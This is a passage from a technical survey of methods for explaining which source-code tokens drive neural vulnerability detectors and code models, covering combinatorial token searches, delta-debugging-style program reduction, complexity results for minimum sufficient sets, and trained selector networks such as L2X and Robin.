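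A cleverer exact method is unlikely to remove this obstacle entirely. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a 2020 result about finding the smallest set of features whose change alters a model's prediction. For a decision tree, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For neural networks the problem is NP-hard, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The result concerns the worst case, so the search may be much easier for a particular detector and function. Still, it explains why practical explainers use a search that usually finds a good set but doesn't guarantee the best one.

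### Building a combination token by token

Of these searches, a greedy one takes the least computation. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) describes a greedy search that starts with an empty set, tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the one that improves the objective most, and repeats until the set has the required size. With 100 tokens and a target of five, this takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 runs. The drawback is that the first token added can't be removed later.

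Zou and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step. The number kept, called the beam width, is 5 in their search. In its basic form, a beam search of this width deletes each token on its own and keeps the five deletions with the best results. It then pairs each of these five tokens with every remaining token, which gives up to 495 pairs for a 100-token input, and again keeps the best five. Searching for sets of five tokens this way takes at most 2,050 runs of the classifier, while an exhaustive search would take about 37,000 times as many. For the 510 tokens that Pintore and colleagues' transformer detectors accept, the maximum is 10,660 runs.

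### Positive and negative tokens

A positive token supports the label the detector predicted, so deleting it makes that label less likely, while a negative token works against that label. Whether a token is positive or negative depends on the predicted label, so a call to `vfprintf` might be positive when the detector predicts "vulnerable" and negative when it predicts "not vulnerable".

Zou and colleagues look for both kinds of token by alternating between two goals. They search for a combination whose deletion flips the label, and then for one whose deletion flips it back. The tokens in the first combination supported the original label, while those in the second supported the opposite label.

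In the paper's worked example, the detector gives a code sample a vulnerability probability of 0.01. Deleting a single logical-and operator, `&&`, raises the probability to 0.86 and flips the label to "vulnerable". The operator is therefore a strong positive token for the verdict "not vulnerable". The token `myString` has a final importance of −0.31, so it is a negative token.

Plain occlusion could not have given `myString` such a large score. In the intact code, the probability of "vulnerable" is 0.01, so deleting a token that pushes it up can lower it by at most 0.01. Once `&&` is deleted, the probability is 0.86, and deleting `myString` can lower it much more. Negative tokens are hard to detect while the classifier is confident in its verdict, so the alternation overturns the verdict before testing for them.

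The 0.86 should be interpreted with some caution, however. In C, `&&` joins two conditions, and deleting it usually leaves code that does not compile. The probability may have jumped because the detector learned that the operator often belongs to a safety check, such as a test that a pointer is valid before the program uses it, or because the resulting sequence of tokens is unlike anything in the detector's training data.

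### Dividing the credit

A search over combinations measures the effect of a group, but ranking tokens requires a score for each one. Zou and colleagues therefore divide the credit for a combination among its members. Reasonable rules for doing this can give different scores. Suppose two tokens lower the output by 0.3 and 0.1 when deleted singly and by 0.8 when deleted together. Dividing the 0.8 in proportion to the single effects gives scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Assigning each token its single effect plus half of the remaining 0.4 gives 0.5 and 0.3. The proportional rule gives no answer for the either-or detector, because both single effects are zero.

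The ranking of two tokens within a combination is therefore less certain than the combination's effect. The scores also don't show which tokens act together, so an explainer that finds a combination should report its tokens as a group.

### Testing the chosen tokens

Zou and colleagues tested their method on the recurrent detectors VulDeePecker and SySeVR. They compared it with Kernel SHAP, LEMNA and a random choice of tokens, deleting five tokens from each input. They report that their explainer reflected the detectors' decisions more faithfully than the existing methods, especially where tokens depended on one another.

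A detector may fail on code with deleted tokens because it has lost evidence or because the damaged code is unlike the code it was trained on. Zou and colleagues helped distinguish these causes by fine-tuning the detector (continuing its training) on code stripped of the chosen tokens, so that such code was no longer new to it. If the detector still labels stripped code badly, the missing tokens probably held information that the rest of the code does not supply. If it labels stripped code well after this training, the rest of the code contains other clues to the label.

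A recovery would not prove that the explainer chose the wrong tokens, though. The original detector may have relied on `vfprintf` alone, while the fine-tuned one learns to use `fgets` instead. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that retraining tests can assess only large sets of explanations at once, so they can't show whether the list for one particular function is right. If an explainer tends to remove library calls from vulnerable code and operators from sound code, a fine-tuned detector can also learn to infer the label from what is missing.

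Zou and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Surprisingly for a method built to find combinations of tokens, separating positive from negative tokens mattered more than modelling combinations. A plausible reason is that deleting a negative token pushes the output back towards the original label, so one negative token in a list of five can cancel much of the effect of deleting the other four. Sorting tokens by sign prevents this even if the explainer ignores combinations. A developer with little computing time may therefore get much of the benefit from a method that scores tokens individually but handles their signs well.

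The full search took 44,048 seconds to explain 3,000 inputs, or about 14.7 seconds each, while Kernel SHAP took 2,532 seconds, or about 0.8 each. An analyst examining one alarm would hardly notice the difference, but it could determine which method a company chooses if it wants to explain every alarm in a large codebase. The gap also makes it harder to compare the quality of the explanations, because Kernel SHAP's estimates improve with more samples and it ran for only about a seventeenth of the time.

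### When the search optimises the test

Zou and colleagues' explainer searches for tokens whose deletion changes the label, and their main test also deletes tokens to see how the detector responds. This gives it an advantage on that test over methods like LEMNA, which do not search for such tokens directly. Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if a deletion test really measures the quality of an explanation, an explainer should search directly for the ranking that does best on it.

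They tried this with a RoBERTa transformer that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their beam search ranks all the words in a sentence. It scores a ranking higher when deleting the top words lowers the model's confidence and when the top words alone restore it. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the average fall in the predicted probability as words are deleted in order of importance. Beam search scored 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP and 0.509 for occlusion.

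The width of the search made little difference. A search that kept only one candidate scored 0.717, higher than LIME, and took 0.38 seconds compared with LIME's 4.75. Widths above ten brought very small gains. This suggests that Zou and colleagues lost little by using a width of five, although the sentences in this test averaged only 19 words and a C function has far more combinations of tokens to search.

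A search can find words whose deletion happens to confuse the model in only one context. Shapley values reduce this risk somewhat by averaging over many contexts. Zhou and Shah checked for the problem by adding random noise to the rankings. The beam search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some measures but stayed the best even under considerable noise, so they conclude that the search overfits to the model slightly at most.

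They also ran a test in which the search had no access to the right answer. They gave the reviews random labels and inserted telltale sentences, so that a newly trained model had to rely on the insertions to predict the label. When only one class had an inserted sentence, beam search ranked 92% of the inserted words among its top words, compared with 84% for LIME. When both classes had one, the figures were 67% for beam search and 72% for LIME. Beam search was competitive on this test but did not have the clear lead it had on the deletion measures.

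Hase and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution. They allowed each explainer the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes through a BERT model, and compared them on six text datasets. Most of the more elaborate methods failed to consistently beat random search, which draws random sets of the required size and keeps the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, deleting the words chosen by random search lowered the model's confidence by 55.8 percentage points, compared with 52.0 for LIME and 46.3 for a beam search that used gradients to guess which words to swap.

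Unlike Zou and colleagues' method, that beam search uses gradients to predict the effect of a change before running the model, so its poor results may come from bad predictions rather than from the beam. The comparison still shows that random search should be one of the baselines. Zou and colleagues' random choice of tokens is a much weaker baseline, since it picks one set without checking whether any other works better.

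Hase and colleagues also measured how much a search can gain from out-of-distribution inputs. They trained a second group of models on both complete texts and texts with most of the words masked, which brought incomplete texts into the training distribution. On BoolQ, random search could lower the original models' confidence by 55.8 points, but the second group's by only 31.6. They attribute the difference to how easily a search can find an incomplete text that pushes a model's confidence to an extreme if the model was trained only on complete ones. A vulnerability detector is open to the same problem if it was trained only on intact code, so part of the effect a search finds in it may come from out-of-distribution inputs.

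### What a step-by-step search misses

A beam search depends on partial combinations looking promising, and in the either-or detector they don't. Deleting any one token leaves the output at 0.9, so all the tokens tie and the search has to pick its five candidates arbitrarily. If it picks at random from 18 tokens, there is a 49% chance that the five include at least one of the two calls, in which case the next step finds the pair. With 100 tokens, the chance is only about 10%. The search gets further chances as its sets grow, but by the time they contain five tokens, it has found the pair in only about a third of cases.

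Random search does far better here. A random set of five out of 100 tokens contains both calls about once in 500 draws. If random search tests 2,050 sets, the most that the beam search would test, it has a 98% chance of finding the pair. The example is extreme, because a real detector rarely returns the same probability twice and even small differences can guide a beam search. But it helps explain why Hase and colleagues found random search hard to beat.

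Only a method they call parallel local search consistently beat it in their study. This method starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries a small change to each, keeping the change only if it improves the result. On BoolQ, it lowered the model's confidence by 72.8 points. Unlike a beam search that only adds tokens, it can drop tokens that turn out to be useless, and its ten starting points make one unlucky choice less likely to decide the outcome.

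Searches often return sets that contain useless tokens. In the either-or example, a set with both calls and three brackets flips the label as well as the two calls alone. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) discusses this problem for SEDC, a search that always extends the most promising set next. For a linear model, SEDC provably finds the smallest set that changes the prediction. It has no such guarantee for nonlinear models, such as neural networks, because it stops after a fixed limit, and part of the set it returns may be enough to change the prediction. An explainer can remove many useless tokens with little computation by putting the tokens back one at a time and checking whether the label stays flipped.

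*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) applies a similar search to programs but replaces tokens instead of deleting them. The search adds one token at a time to the most promising set and tests whether replacing the tokens in that set can change the prediction. Once a set works, the search stops extending it, since a larger set would only make the explanation longer. Replacement could clarify Zou and colleagues' example, because changing `&&` to `||` keeps the condition syntactically valid, so a jump in the probability would be harder to blame on broken syntax. However, each position has many possible replacements, so the search has more combinations to test.

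### Finding combinations without building them up

Newer methods avoid the problem of the first step by sampling many deletions at once and working out the combinations afterwards. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, relies on the observation that a model's output usually depends on a small number of input combinations, most with fewer than five members. It represents the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination, and assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero. It then uses a technique from error-correcting codes to choose which sets of tokens to delete, so that the large terms can be identified from the model's outputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that score combinations.

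*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find combinations of up to five among 100 inputs. The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many, which would bring this example close to the 2,050 runs of a beam search. It masks random parts of the input, runs the model and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs. It then extracts the important combinations from the trees and computes which tokens to remove for the largest effect, without running the model again.

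The trees work because large combinations tend to contain smaller ones that also matter. Butler and colleagues took the largest terms in the sum and checked how often a combination still appeared among them after losing one member. On film reviews and image captions, the rate was consistently above 80%. This doesn't vindicate step-by-step search, because their terms average over all possible masks, while a beam search starts from the full input. For the either-or detector, the terms for `fgets`, for `vfprintf` and for the pair are all equally large, because in many random masks one call is already missing and the other makes a difference. Deleting just one call from the full input has no effect, because the other is still there.

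Across four datasets, the features that ProxySPEX selected influenced the output over 20% more than those selected by a method that scores features individually. The models included Llama 3 versions with 8 billion parameters, far larger than the detectors Zou and colleagues explained, but the inputs were reviews, questions and captioned images. ProxySPEX may work less well on source code, because it hides about half of the input in a typical run and so produces out-of-distribution code, as LIME does.

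## Reducing a program to the tokens that suffice

The searches in the previous section mostly looked for tokens whose deletion changes the label. An explainer can instead delete as much of the program as possible while keeping the label the same, then present the remaining tokens. These tokens are sufficient by construction, and nobody has to choose k in advance.

### Delta debugging

Programmers already had an algorithm for this kind of trimming. In July 1999, the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports that someone still had to cut down to the part that caused the failure. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work with an algorithm called delta debugging. In one case it reduced 896 lines of HTML to the single line that crashed the browser. The same algorithm can explain a classifier's decision if it tests whether the classifier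 still returns the same label instead of whether the browser still crashes.

Delta debugging first splits the input into two chunks and tests each on its own. If one keeps the label, the algorithm discards the other and starts again. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller chunks. It tests each of these alone, then tests the input with each chunk deleted in turn, keeping the first deletion that preserves the label. If every deletion changes the label, it halves the chunks again, or stops if they are already single tokens.

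The call `vfprintf(stdout, data, args)` has eight tokens, not counting the semicolon. Suppose a detector flags code only if it contains both `vfprintf` and `data`. The table shows the algorithm's steps on this call and counts only runs on new inputs.

| Code at this stage | Tokens per chunk | Deletion that keeps the alarm | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vfprintf ( stdout , data , args )` | 4 | none | 2 |
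| `vfprintf ( stdout , data , args )` | 2 | `stdout ,` | 6 |
| `vfprintf ( data , args )` | 2 | `args )` | 2 |
| `vfprintf ( data ,` | 2 | none | 0 |
| `vfprintf ( data ,` | 1 | `(` | 6 |
| `vfprintf data ,` | 1 | `,` | 2 |
| `vfprintf data` | 1 | none | 0 |

The algorithm needs 18 runs to isolate the two tokens, while testing every subset of the eight would take 256. For n tokens, Hildebrandt and Zeller give a worst case of n² + 3n runs, which is 2,650 for VulDeePecker's 50-token window and 261,630 for the 510 tokens of a transformer detector. If a single token is responsible, the search takes at most 2·log₂(n) runs, or about 18 for 510 tokens.

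The result is what Hildebrandt and Zeller call 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any one of the remaining tokens changes the label. Deleting two or more together might still preserve the label. The algorithm does not rule this out, because doing so could require testing every subset of the remaining tokens.

### Characters, tokens and syntax trees

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, used a tool called SIVAND to apply delta debugging to models of code. They tested it on Code2Vec and Code2Seq, which predicted a Java method's name from its body, and on a recurrent network and a transformer for detecting misused variables in Python functions.

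In one example, Code2Vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. The body held several clues, including a parameter called `savedInstanceState` and a call to `setContentView`, both typical of Android. SIVAND, deleting single characters, removed all of them and was left with this:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The model still predicted `onCreate` with a score of 0.79, so the call to a method of the same name was enough. During the reduction, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.46 and then rose to 0.86 as SIVAND deleted more of the program.

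The programs averaged about 80 tokens, and SIVAND made most of them two to five times shorter. Some tokens had to stay because the name models accept only code that parses and the variable models need every occurrence of the variables. Of the removable tokens, SIVAND removed an average of 61% to 62% for the name models, 89% for the transformer and 94% for the recurrent network. Programs with wrong predictions shrank about as much as those with correct ones (65% and 63%), so a short sufficient set doesn't indicate that the prediction is right.

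SIVAND tried between 237 and 355 candidates per program on average, far below the worst case of 6,640 for 80 tokens. This took three to four seconds for the variable models, but 59 seconds for Code2Seq and 106 for Code2Vec. At the Code2Vec rate, 10,000 functions would take almost 300 hours. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) also gives SIVAND's running time for 10,000 functions as hundreds of hours. The paper's own method for shortening programs takes two minutes because it does not run a model after every deletion.

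Only about a tenth of SIVAND's candidates for the name models parsed, so much of its computation was wasted. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) therefore replaced delta debugging with Perses, a program reducer that uses the language's grammar. Perses parses the program into a tree whose branches are units such as statements and expressions. It deletes a branch only if the rest is still valid code and the prediction stays the same. One deletion can make another possible, so Perses goes over the tree repeatedly until it can delete no more branches.

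On the two name models, Perses removed 20% more tokens than delta debugging on average. It needed about five reduction steps, while delta debugging needed about 20 for most methods and more than 50 for methods of around 100 lines. Perses took eight minutes to reduce each of these long methods, and delta debugging took 17. These times exclude loading the model, which Perses did at every step and delta debugging did only once, so the actual time saved was smaller.

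The tokens that Perses keeps also seem to matter in the intact program. For ten common method names, the 2022 study listed key tokens, those that appeared in at least half of a name's reduced programs, such as `void`, `String` and `args` for `main`. It then renamed variables in the original programs. Renaming a variable changed Code2Seq's prediction in 14% of cases overall, compared with 38% for variables on the Perses list and 19% for those on the delta debugging list.

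Deleting single characters rather than whole tokens removes another 10% to 20% of the characters. But it produces names like `ve` that were never in the program, so the result is no longer a subset of the program's tokens.

### One program, several minimal sets

The either-or detector, which flags code containing `fgets` or `vfprintf`, shows how much the result can depend on the order of the tests. Delta debugging splits the 18-token example into its two lines. The first line alone still triggers the alarm, so the algorithm discards the second and reaches `fgets` after four runs. If it had tested the second line first, it would have returned `vfprintf`. Each answer is a smallest possible sufficient set, but an analyst who sees only one cannot tell from it that the other exists.

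Rabin (2022), in *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models*, gives an example with a trained network. Code2Seq predicted the name `main` for a Java method that sets a configuration property and then calls `Main.main(args)`. Three ways of reducing the method left three different programs, and Code2Seq still predicted `main` for all of them:

| Unit of deletion | What remained |
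|---|---|
| Character | `d f(Sg[]r) {y(C,""); Main(ar); }` |
| Token | `void f(String[]args) { (""); (args); }` |
| Branch of the syntax tree | `void f(String args) { }` |

An analyst who saw only the first row would conclude that the model copies the name from the call to `Main`. The third row contains no part of that call and suggests that the model recognises the typical signature of a `main` method. Rabin regards the different results as additional explanations of the same prediction. That is reasonable if the analyst sees all of them, but a tool that shows only one leaves the analyst unaware of the others.

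The example also shows that a 1-minimal set can be much larger than necessary. The second row has 18 tokens and the third has eight, all of which appear in the second row in the same order, so deleting the other ten together would have kept the prediction. Deleting one token at a time probably didn't reach the smaller set because Code2Seq needs code that parses, and removing `[` without `]` breaks the syntax.

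### Sufficient but not necessary

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, applied delta debugging to vulnerability detectors built on a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network. They took code that a detector had correctly flagged, removed as much as they could while the detector still flagged it, and used Infer, a conventional analysis tool, to check whether the vulnerability remained. Every reduced version had to compile. More than 85% of the samples could be reduced.

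In many cases the flaw was gone but the detector still flagged the reduced program. Recall, the share of vulnerable samples that a detector flags, was in the high 90s. When Suneja and colleagues counted a detection only if the flaw survived the reduction, recall fell to the low 60s or below. They conclude that the detectors presumably rely on features unrelated to vulnerabilities.

This shows that the detectors could raise those alarms without the flaw, but not that they ignored the flaw in the complete program. A detector might respond both to the flaw and to a harmless token that often accompanies it, and the reduction may have happened to keep the harmless token.

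Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) raise this objection to SIVAND in *WheaCha*. In their example, a graph network correctly names a Java method `addItem`. The method adds an item to a list and includes the statement `log("Add item;")`. That statement alone is sufficient for the prediction, but deleting it from the full method barely changes the network's probabilities, so they argue that it cannot be the reason for the prediction. In their experiments, deleting the tokens that SIVAND finds hardly ever changed a prediction.

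To fix this, they also require the tokens that explain a prediction to be necessary. They call these tokens the "wheat" and the rest the "chaff". The wheat is the smallest part of the program that keeps the prediction the same on its own and changes it when removed. In the example, the wheat is `mItems.add();`. Without it, the network predicts `retQueue`, the name of another method called in the body.

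Delta debugging handles this double requirement badly. It works best when adding tokens to a successful set never makes the set fail, a property called monotony, which neural networks do not guarantee. On the `addItem` method, delta debugging stopped with the tokens `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`. Deleting `size`, `return` or `position` would have brought this set closer to the wheat, but deleting any one of them on its own changed the prediction.

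Wang and colleagues instead use a two-stage search. The first stage tests each statement alone, then every pair, then every set of three, until it finds a combination that is sufficient and necessary. In over a million programs, it never needed more than three statements. The second stage deletes whatever parts of those statements it can. If it can't delete a name, it tries replacing the name with a word the model has never seen, which shows whether the prediction depends on that particular name or only on something being there.

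They tested the method on four models, including CodeBERT. The fragments averaged 5.7 to 9.9 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, while delta debugging under the same two requirements left 10 to 17. Each search took less than 20 seconds on average. In about half to three quarters of cases, the wheat consisted only of identifiers with no syntax connecting them.

The search does not guarantee the smallest fragment, so Wang and colleagues checked 79,208 of its results by brute force. The check took almost three months and found no smaller fragments. They limited it to short programs and small fragments to make it feasible, so the search may do worse on long functions.

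They also tested whether the fragments depended on the models' reactions to unfamiliar, incomplete code. They retrained the models with fragments added to the training data and searched again. The wheat stayed identical in 92% to 97% of programs, compared with 38% to 46% for SIVAND's fragments. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the added fragments came from their own search. Many of the added fragments also kept their original program's label, which taught the models to keep making the same predictions from them.

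Methods that score tokens individually often missed some of the wheat. Even the top half of the tokens ranked by integrated gradients contained all of it in only 9% to 14% of programs, compared with 6% to 16% for SHAP and 51% to 63% for attention. This does not prove that the scores are wrong, since they measure something else, but an analyst who wants a sufficient and necessary set should not expect to get one by taking the top tokens from a ranking.

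Requiring necessity solves one problem with the either-or detector, because the wheat is now both `fgets` and `vfprintf`. But the wheat is the same pair for the detector that flags code only if both names occur, so it does not distinguish the two detectors on its own. Delta debugging does, because it returns one name for the either-or detector and both names for the other. An analyst can therefore learn more from running both searches than from running either alone.

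Wang and colleagues prove that every prediction has some wheat, because the whole method body qualifies if nothing smaller does. Their proof assumes that removing the whole body changes the prediction. This assumption fails when a detector labels both the method and an empty input "not vulnerable", so such a prediction may have no wheat.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1, such as whether a word occurs in the code. They define a sufficient reason as a set of features whose values fix the label whatever values the other features take. This is a much stricter requirement than delta debugging's, which is only that the label stays the same when the other tokens are removed. A minimum sufficient reason is a sufficient reason with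 the fewest features.

For a linear classifier, a minimum sufficient reason is easy to find. Suppose a detector computes

```
score = 4·vfprintf + 3·fgets + 1·stdin − 2·"%s" − 3
```

and flags the code if the score is at least 0. Each word stands for 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. A program with the first three words and no `"%s"` scores 5. If every feature were free to change, the score could fall as low as −5, with only `"%s"` present. Fixing `vfprintf` at 1 raises this worst case by 4, fixing `fgets` raises it by 3, fixing the absence of `"%s"` raises it by 2, and fixing `stdin` raises it by 1.

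These gains add up, so the best strategy is to take the largest first. Fixing `vfprintf` raises the worst case to −1, and also fixing `fgets` raises it to 2, which guarantees the alarm. No single feature is enough, so two is the minimum. This set is not unique, because `vfprintf` and the absence of `"%s"` also guarantee the alarm, with a worst case of 1. A method that only deletes tokens could not find this second set, since it involves a token that isn't in the program.

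In a neural network, the effect of fixing one feature depends on the others, so ranking features once no longer works. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes hard in two ways. First, even checking whether a given set of features suffices is coNP-complete. One counterexample, a setting of the other features that changes the decision, is enough to reject the set, but no one knows a fast general way to establish that there are none. With five of 50 binary features fixed, the other 45 can take about 35 trillion combinations of values.

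Second, the algorithm has to find the right set among an enormous number of candidates, each of which needs that check. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, even if finding one may take very long. Here, even verifying a solution is hard. This puts the search in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems would be only as hard as those in NP if a computer could get instant answers to NP questions. Researchers strongly believe that the hardest problems in this class, including this one, are harder than anything in NP. Decision trees are an intermediate case, since checking a set is easy but finding the smallest one is NP-complete.

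*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends these results to networks with other kinds of input and to weaker definitions of sufficiency. Finding the smallest sufficient set is still NP-complete when the features outside it take one fixed baseline value, such as a mask token. This version is the closest to delta debugging.

Bassan and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest set is hard in the worst case. For any positive ε, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest. Returning all n features explains nothing, yet it is already within a factor of n, so no fast algorithm can guarantee much better unless P = NP. The brute-force check of the wheat suggests that trained models are easier to explain than the worst case, at least on small programs.

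### Networks that report their own sufficient tokens

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to produce a sufficient set along with its prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training (SST). The network has two outputs that share hidden layers. One predicts the label, and the other gives every token a number between 0 and 1. The tokens with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation.

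During training, each input goes through the network twice. The first pass produces a label and a set of tokens. For the second pass, the training procedure keeps those tokens, masks the others and runs the network again. It then adjusts the network to reduce a sum of three losses:

```
loss = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card
```

L_pred penalises a wrong label on the first pass. L_faith penalises a second pass that disagrees with the first, which pushes the network towards sufficient sets. L_card penalises the sum of the numbers given to the tokens, which pushes the network towards small sets. The user sets λ and ξ to balance the three terms.

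How the other tokens are masked determines what a set is sufficient for. Training can replace them with a mask token or random tokens. For images, it can also search for small changes to the other pixels that would overturn the prediction.

Bassan and colleagues tested SST with BERT, a language model from 2018. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. They compared SST with Anchors and SIS, which search for sufficient sets after training. The table shows how much of the text each method kept and how often the label stayed the same when a mask token replaced the rest.

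| Method | Reviews: tokens kept | Reviews: label survived | Sentence pairs: tokens kept | Sentence pairs: label survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.2% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| SST | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39% | 95.9% |

SST took about a thousandth of a second per explanation, while Anchors and SIS averaged between 15 and 95 seconds. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks. The comparison of sufficiency is slightly uneven because the SST networks were trained on masked text, while Anchors and SIS explained ordinary networks that were not.

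The explanations are also long. At 29%, the explanation of a 200-token function would contain 58 tokens, which is hardly easier to read than the function. With random tokens in place of the mask, SST kept 50% of the tokens in the reviews and 54% in the sentence pairs. Bassan and colleagues observed on images of digits that explanation size settles at 50% when ξ is close to zero, because the explanation output then barely changes during training. The similar figures for text may mean that the output had learned little about which tokens to leave out.

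SST did much better on some images. For handwritten digits, it kept 1.4% of the pixels, and small adversarial changes to the rest left the label unchanged in 99% of cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it kept 0.5% of the pixels, but the label stayed the same in only 81% of cases and accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

Bassan and colleagues did not test SST on source code. A developer using it on a vulnerability detector would have to retrain the detector, which would take about twice the usual computation or more. The explanations would then describe the retrained detector, not the original.

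## Training a network to pick the tokens

A selector is a separate network that learns to pick the important tokens for a detector. Training it leaves the detector unchanged, whereas Bassan and colleagues' method retrains the detector. The selector trains once on many inputs and then explains each new one in a single pass, while LIME or a beam search has to start over for each input.

The selector has no correct answers to learn from, because nobody knows which tokens a detector used. Training therefore scores a choice of tokens by how well another network can predict the detector's label from them. This allows a fault called leakage, in which the other network infers the label from the selector's choice of tokens rather than from their content.

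### L2X: the most informative k tokens

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a selector called L2X. Its objective is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the chosen tokens x_S and the classifier's label y:

```
maximise  I(X_S ; Y)  over all selectors that keep k tokens
I(X_S ; Y) = average of  log₂ [ P(y | x_S) / P(y) ]
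```

Suppose a classifier flags half of all functions as vulnerable. An observer who sees no tokens has one bit of uncertainty about the label. If the chosen tokens always determine the label, the mutual information between the tokens and the label is 1 bit. If they only make one of the labels 90% likely, it is 0.53 bits. The labels come from the classifier, so training doesn't require knowing which functions are really vulnerable.

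The term P(y | x_S) is the classifier's average behaviour over all programs that contain the chosen tokens, which nobody can compute directly. Chen and colleagues estimate it with a second network, the approximator. It receives the vectors of the chosen tokens, with zeros everywhere else, and returns a probability Q(y | x_S). For any approximator,

```
average of log P(y | x_S)  ≥  average of log Q(y | x_S)
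```

and the two sides are equal only if Q matches P. The right-hand side therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, called a variational lower bound. In the example, an approximator that returns 70% where 90% is correct would put the bound at 0.36 bits instead of 0.53. L2X trains the selector and the approximator together to push this bound up.

Training also needs gradients, and a hard choice between keeping and dropping a token doesn't provide any, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the choice as it was. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. The selector assigns each token i a probability p(i), and a random draw turns these probabilities into weights:

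```
C(i) = exp( (log p(i) + G(i)) / τ ) / Σ exp( (log p(j) + G(j)) / τ )
```

G(i) is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and the sum runs over all tokens j. When the temperature τ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, which is token i with probability p(i). Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.1. L2X draws k sets of weights this way and multiplies each token's vector by that token's highest weight across the draws. The approximator then receives up to k token vectors almost unchanged and the rest close to zero. Every step is smooth, so the gradients reach the selector.

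After training, the selector no longer needs the noise or the approximator. It scores all the tokens in one forward pass, and the k tokens with the highest scores form the explanation.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional network that classifies film reviews, which average 231 words. Given only the ten words L2X chose, the network gave the same label as for the full review over 90% of the time. People who saw only those ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. L2X was also much faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP on 10,000 inputs from artificial datasets, even counting its training time.

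The advantage may be mostly speed. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test on film reviews, using ten words from each. The network's label stayed the same in 89.2% of cases with L2X's words and 89.8% with LIME's, but L2X took about 0.0001 seconds per review and LIME about 0.03.

L2X keeps the same number of tokens for every input, although one alarm may depend on a single call and another on a dozen tokens. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector decides separately whether to keep each token, and training maximises the average of log Q(y | x_S) − λ|S|, where |S| is the number of tokens kept. A token is therefore worth keeping only if it raises log Q(y | x_S) by more than λ. INVASE trains the selector with an actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, in which a third network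 provides a baseline for evaluating the selector's choices.

### Robin: a selector for code

Li, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to code classifiers in *Robin*. They started from a weakness in the earlier search method. They applied that method to a program that compares two strings, then renamed the program's variables and applied it again. The classifier gave both versions the same label, but the two lists of five important tokens shared only one token.

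Robin has a selector and two approximators. The selector reuses the design of the classifier's early layers and adds a new output with one number per feature. One approximator predicts the label from the chosen features, and the other predicts it from all the rest, an idea that Li and colleagues took from work like that of Liang and colleagues. Training alternates between two steps:

```
update the approximators to minimise  L_chosen + L_rest
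update the selector to minimise       L_chosen − L_rest + L_diff
```

L_chosen and L_rest are the prediction errors of the two approximators, one of which sees the chosen features and the other the rest. Each approximator is trained to minimize its own error, while the selector is trained to lower L_chosen and raise L_rest. This favors features that are sufficient for the prediction and whose removal makes it worse.

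L_diff penalises a selection that changes when the code's style changes. For each training program, Robin generates variants with different names, layout or declarations but the same behaviour, and discards any variant that the classifier labels differently. It then compares the selections by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both selections divided by the number in either. Two selections of ten features that share seven have a similarity of 7/13, or 0.54, so the penalty is 0.46.

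The last stage of training uses mixup, which blends a program's vectors with those of a restyled variant of a randomly drawn program, and blends their labels in the same proportion, such as 70% to 30%. The blends don't correspond to real programs, but they give the selector more varied training data. Only the selector's weights change during this stage.

Li and colleagues tested Robin on two classifiers. DL-CAIS uses a recurrent network followed by a random forest to identify which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ program, and was right for 88.24% of programs. Its 800 features are word frequencies, so explanations of its decisions are lists of words rather than tokens at particular positions. TBCNN is a convolutional network that uses a C program's syntax tree to identify which of 104 exercises the program solves. It takes 200 features and had an accuracy of 96.72%.

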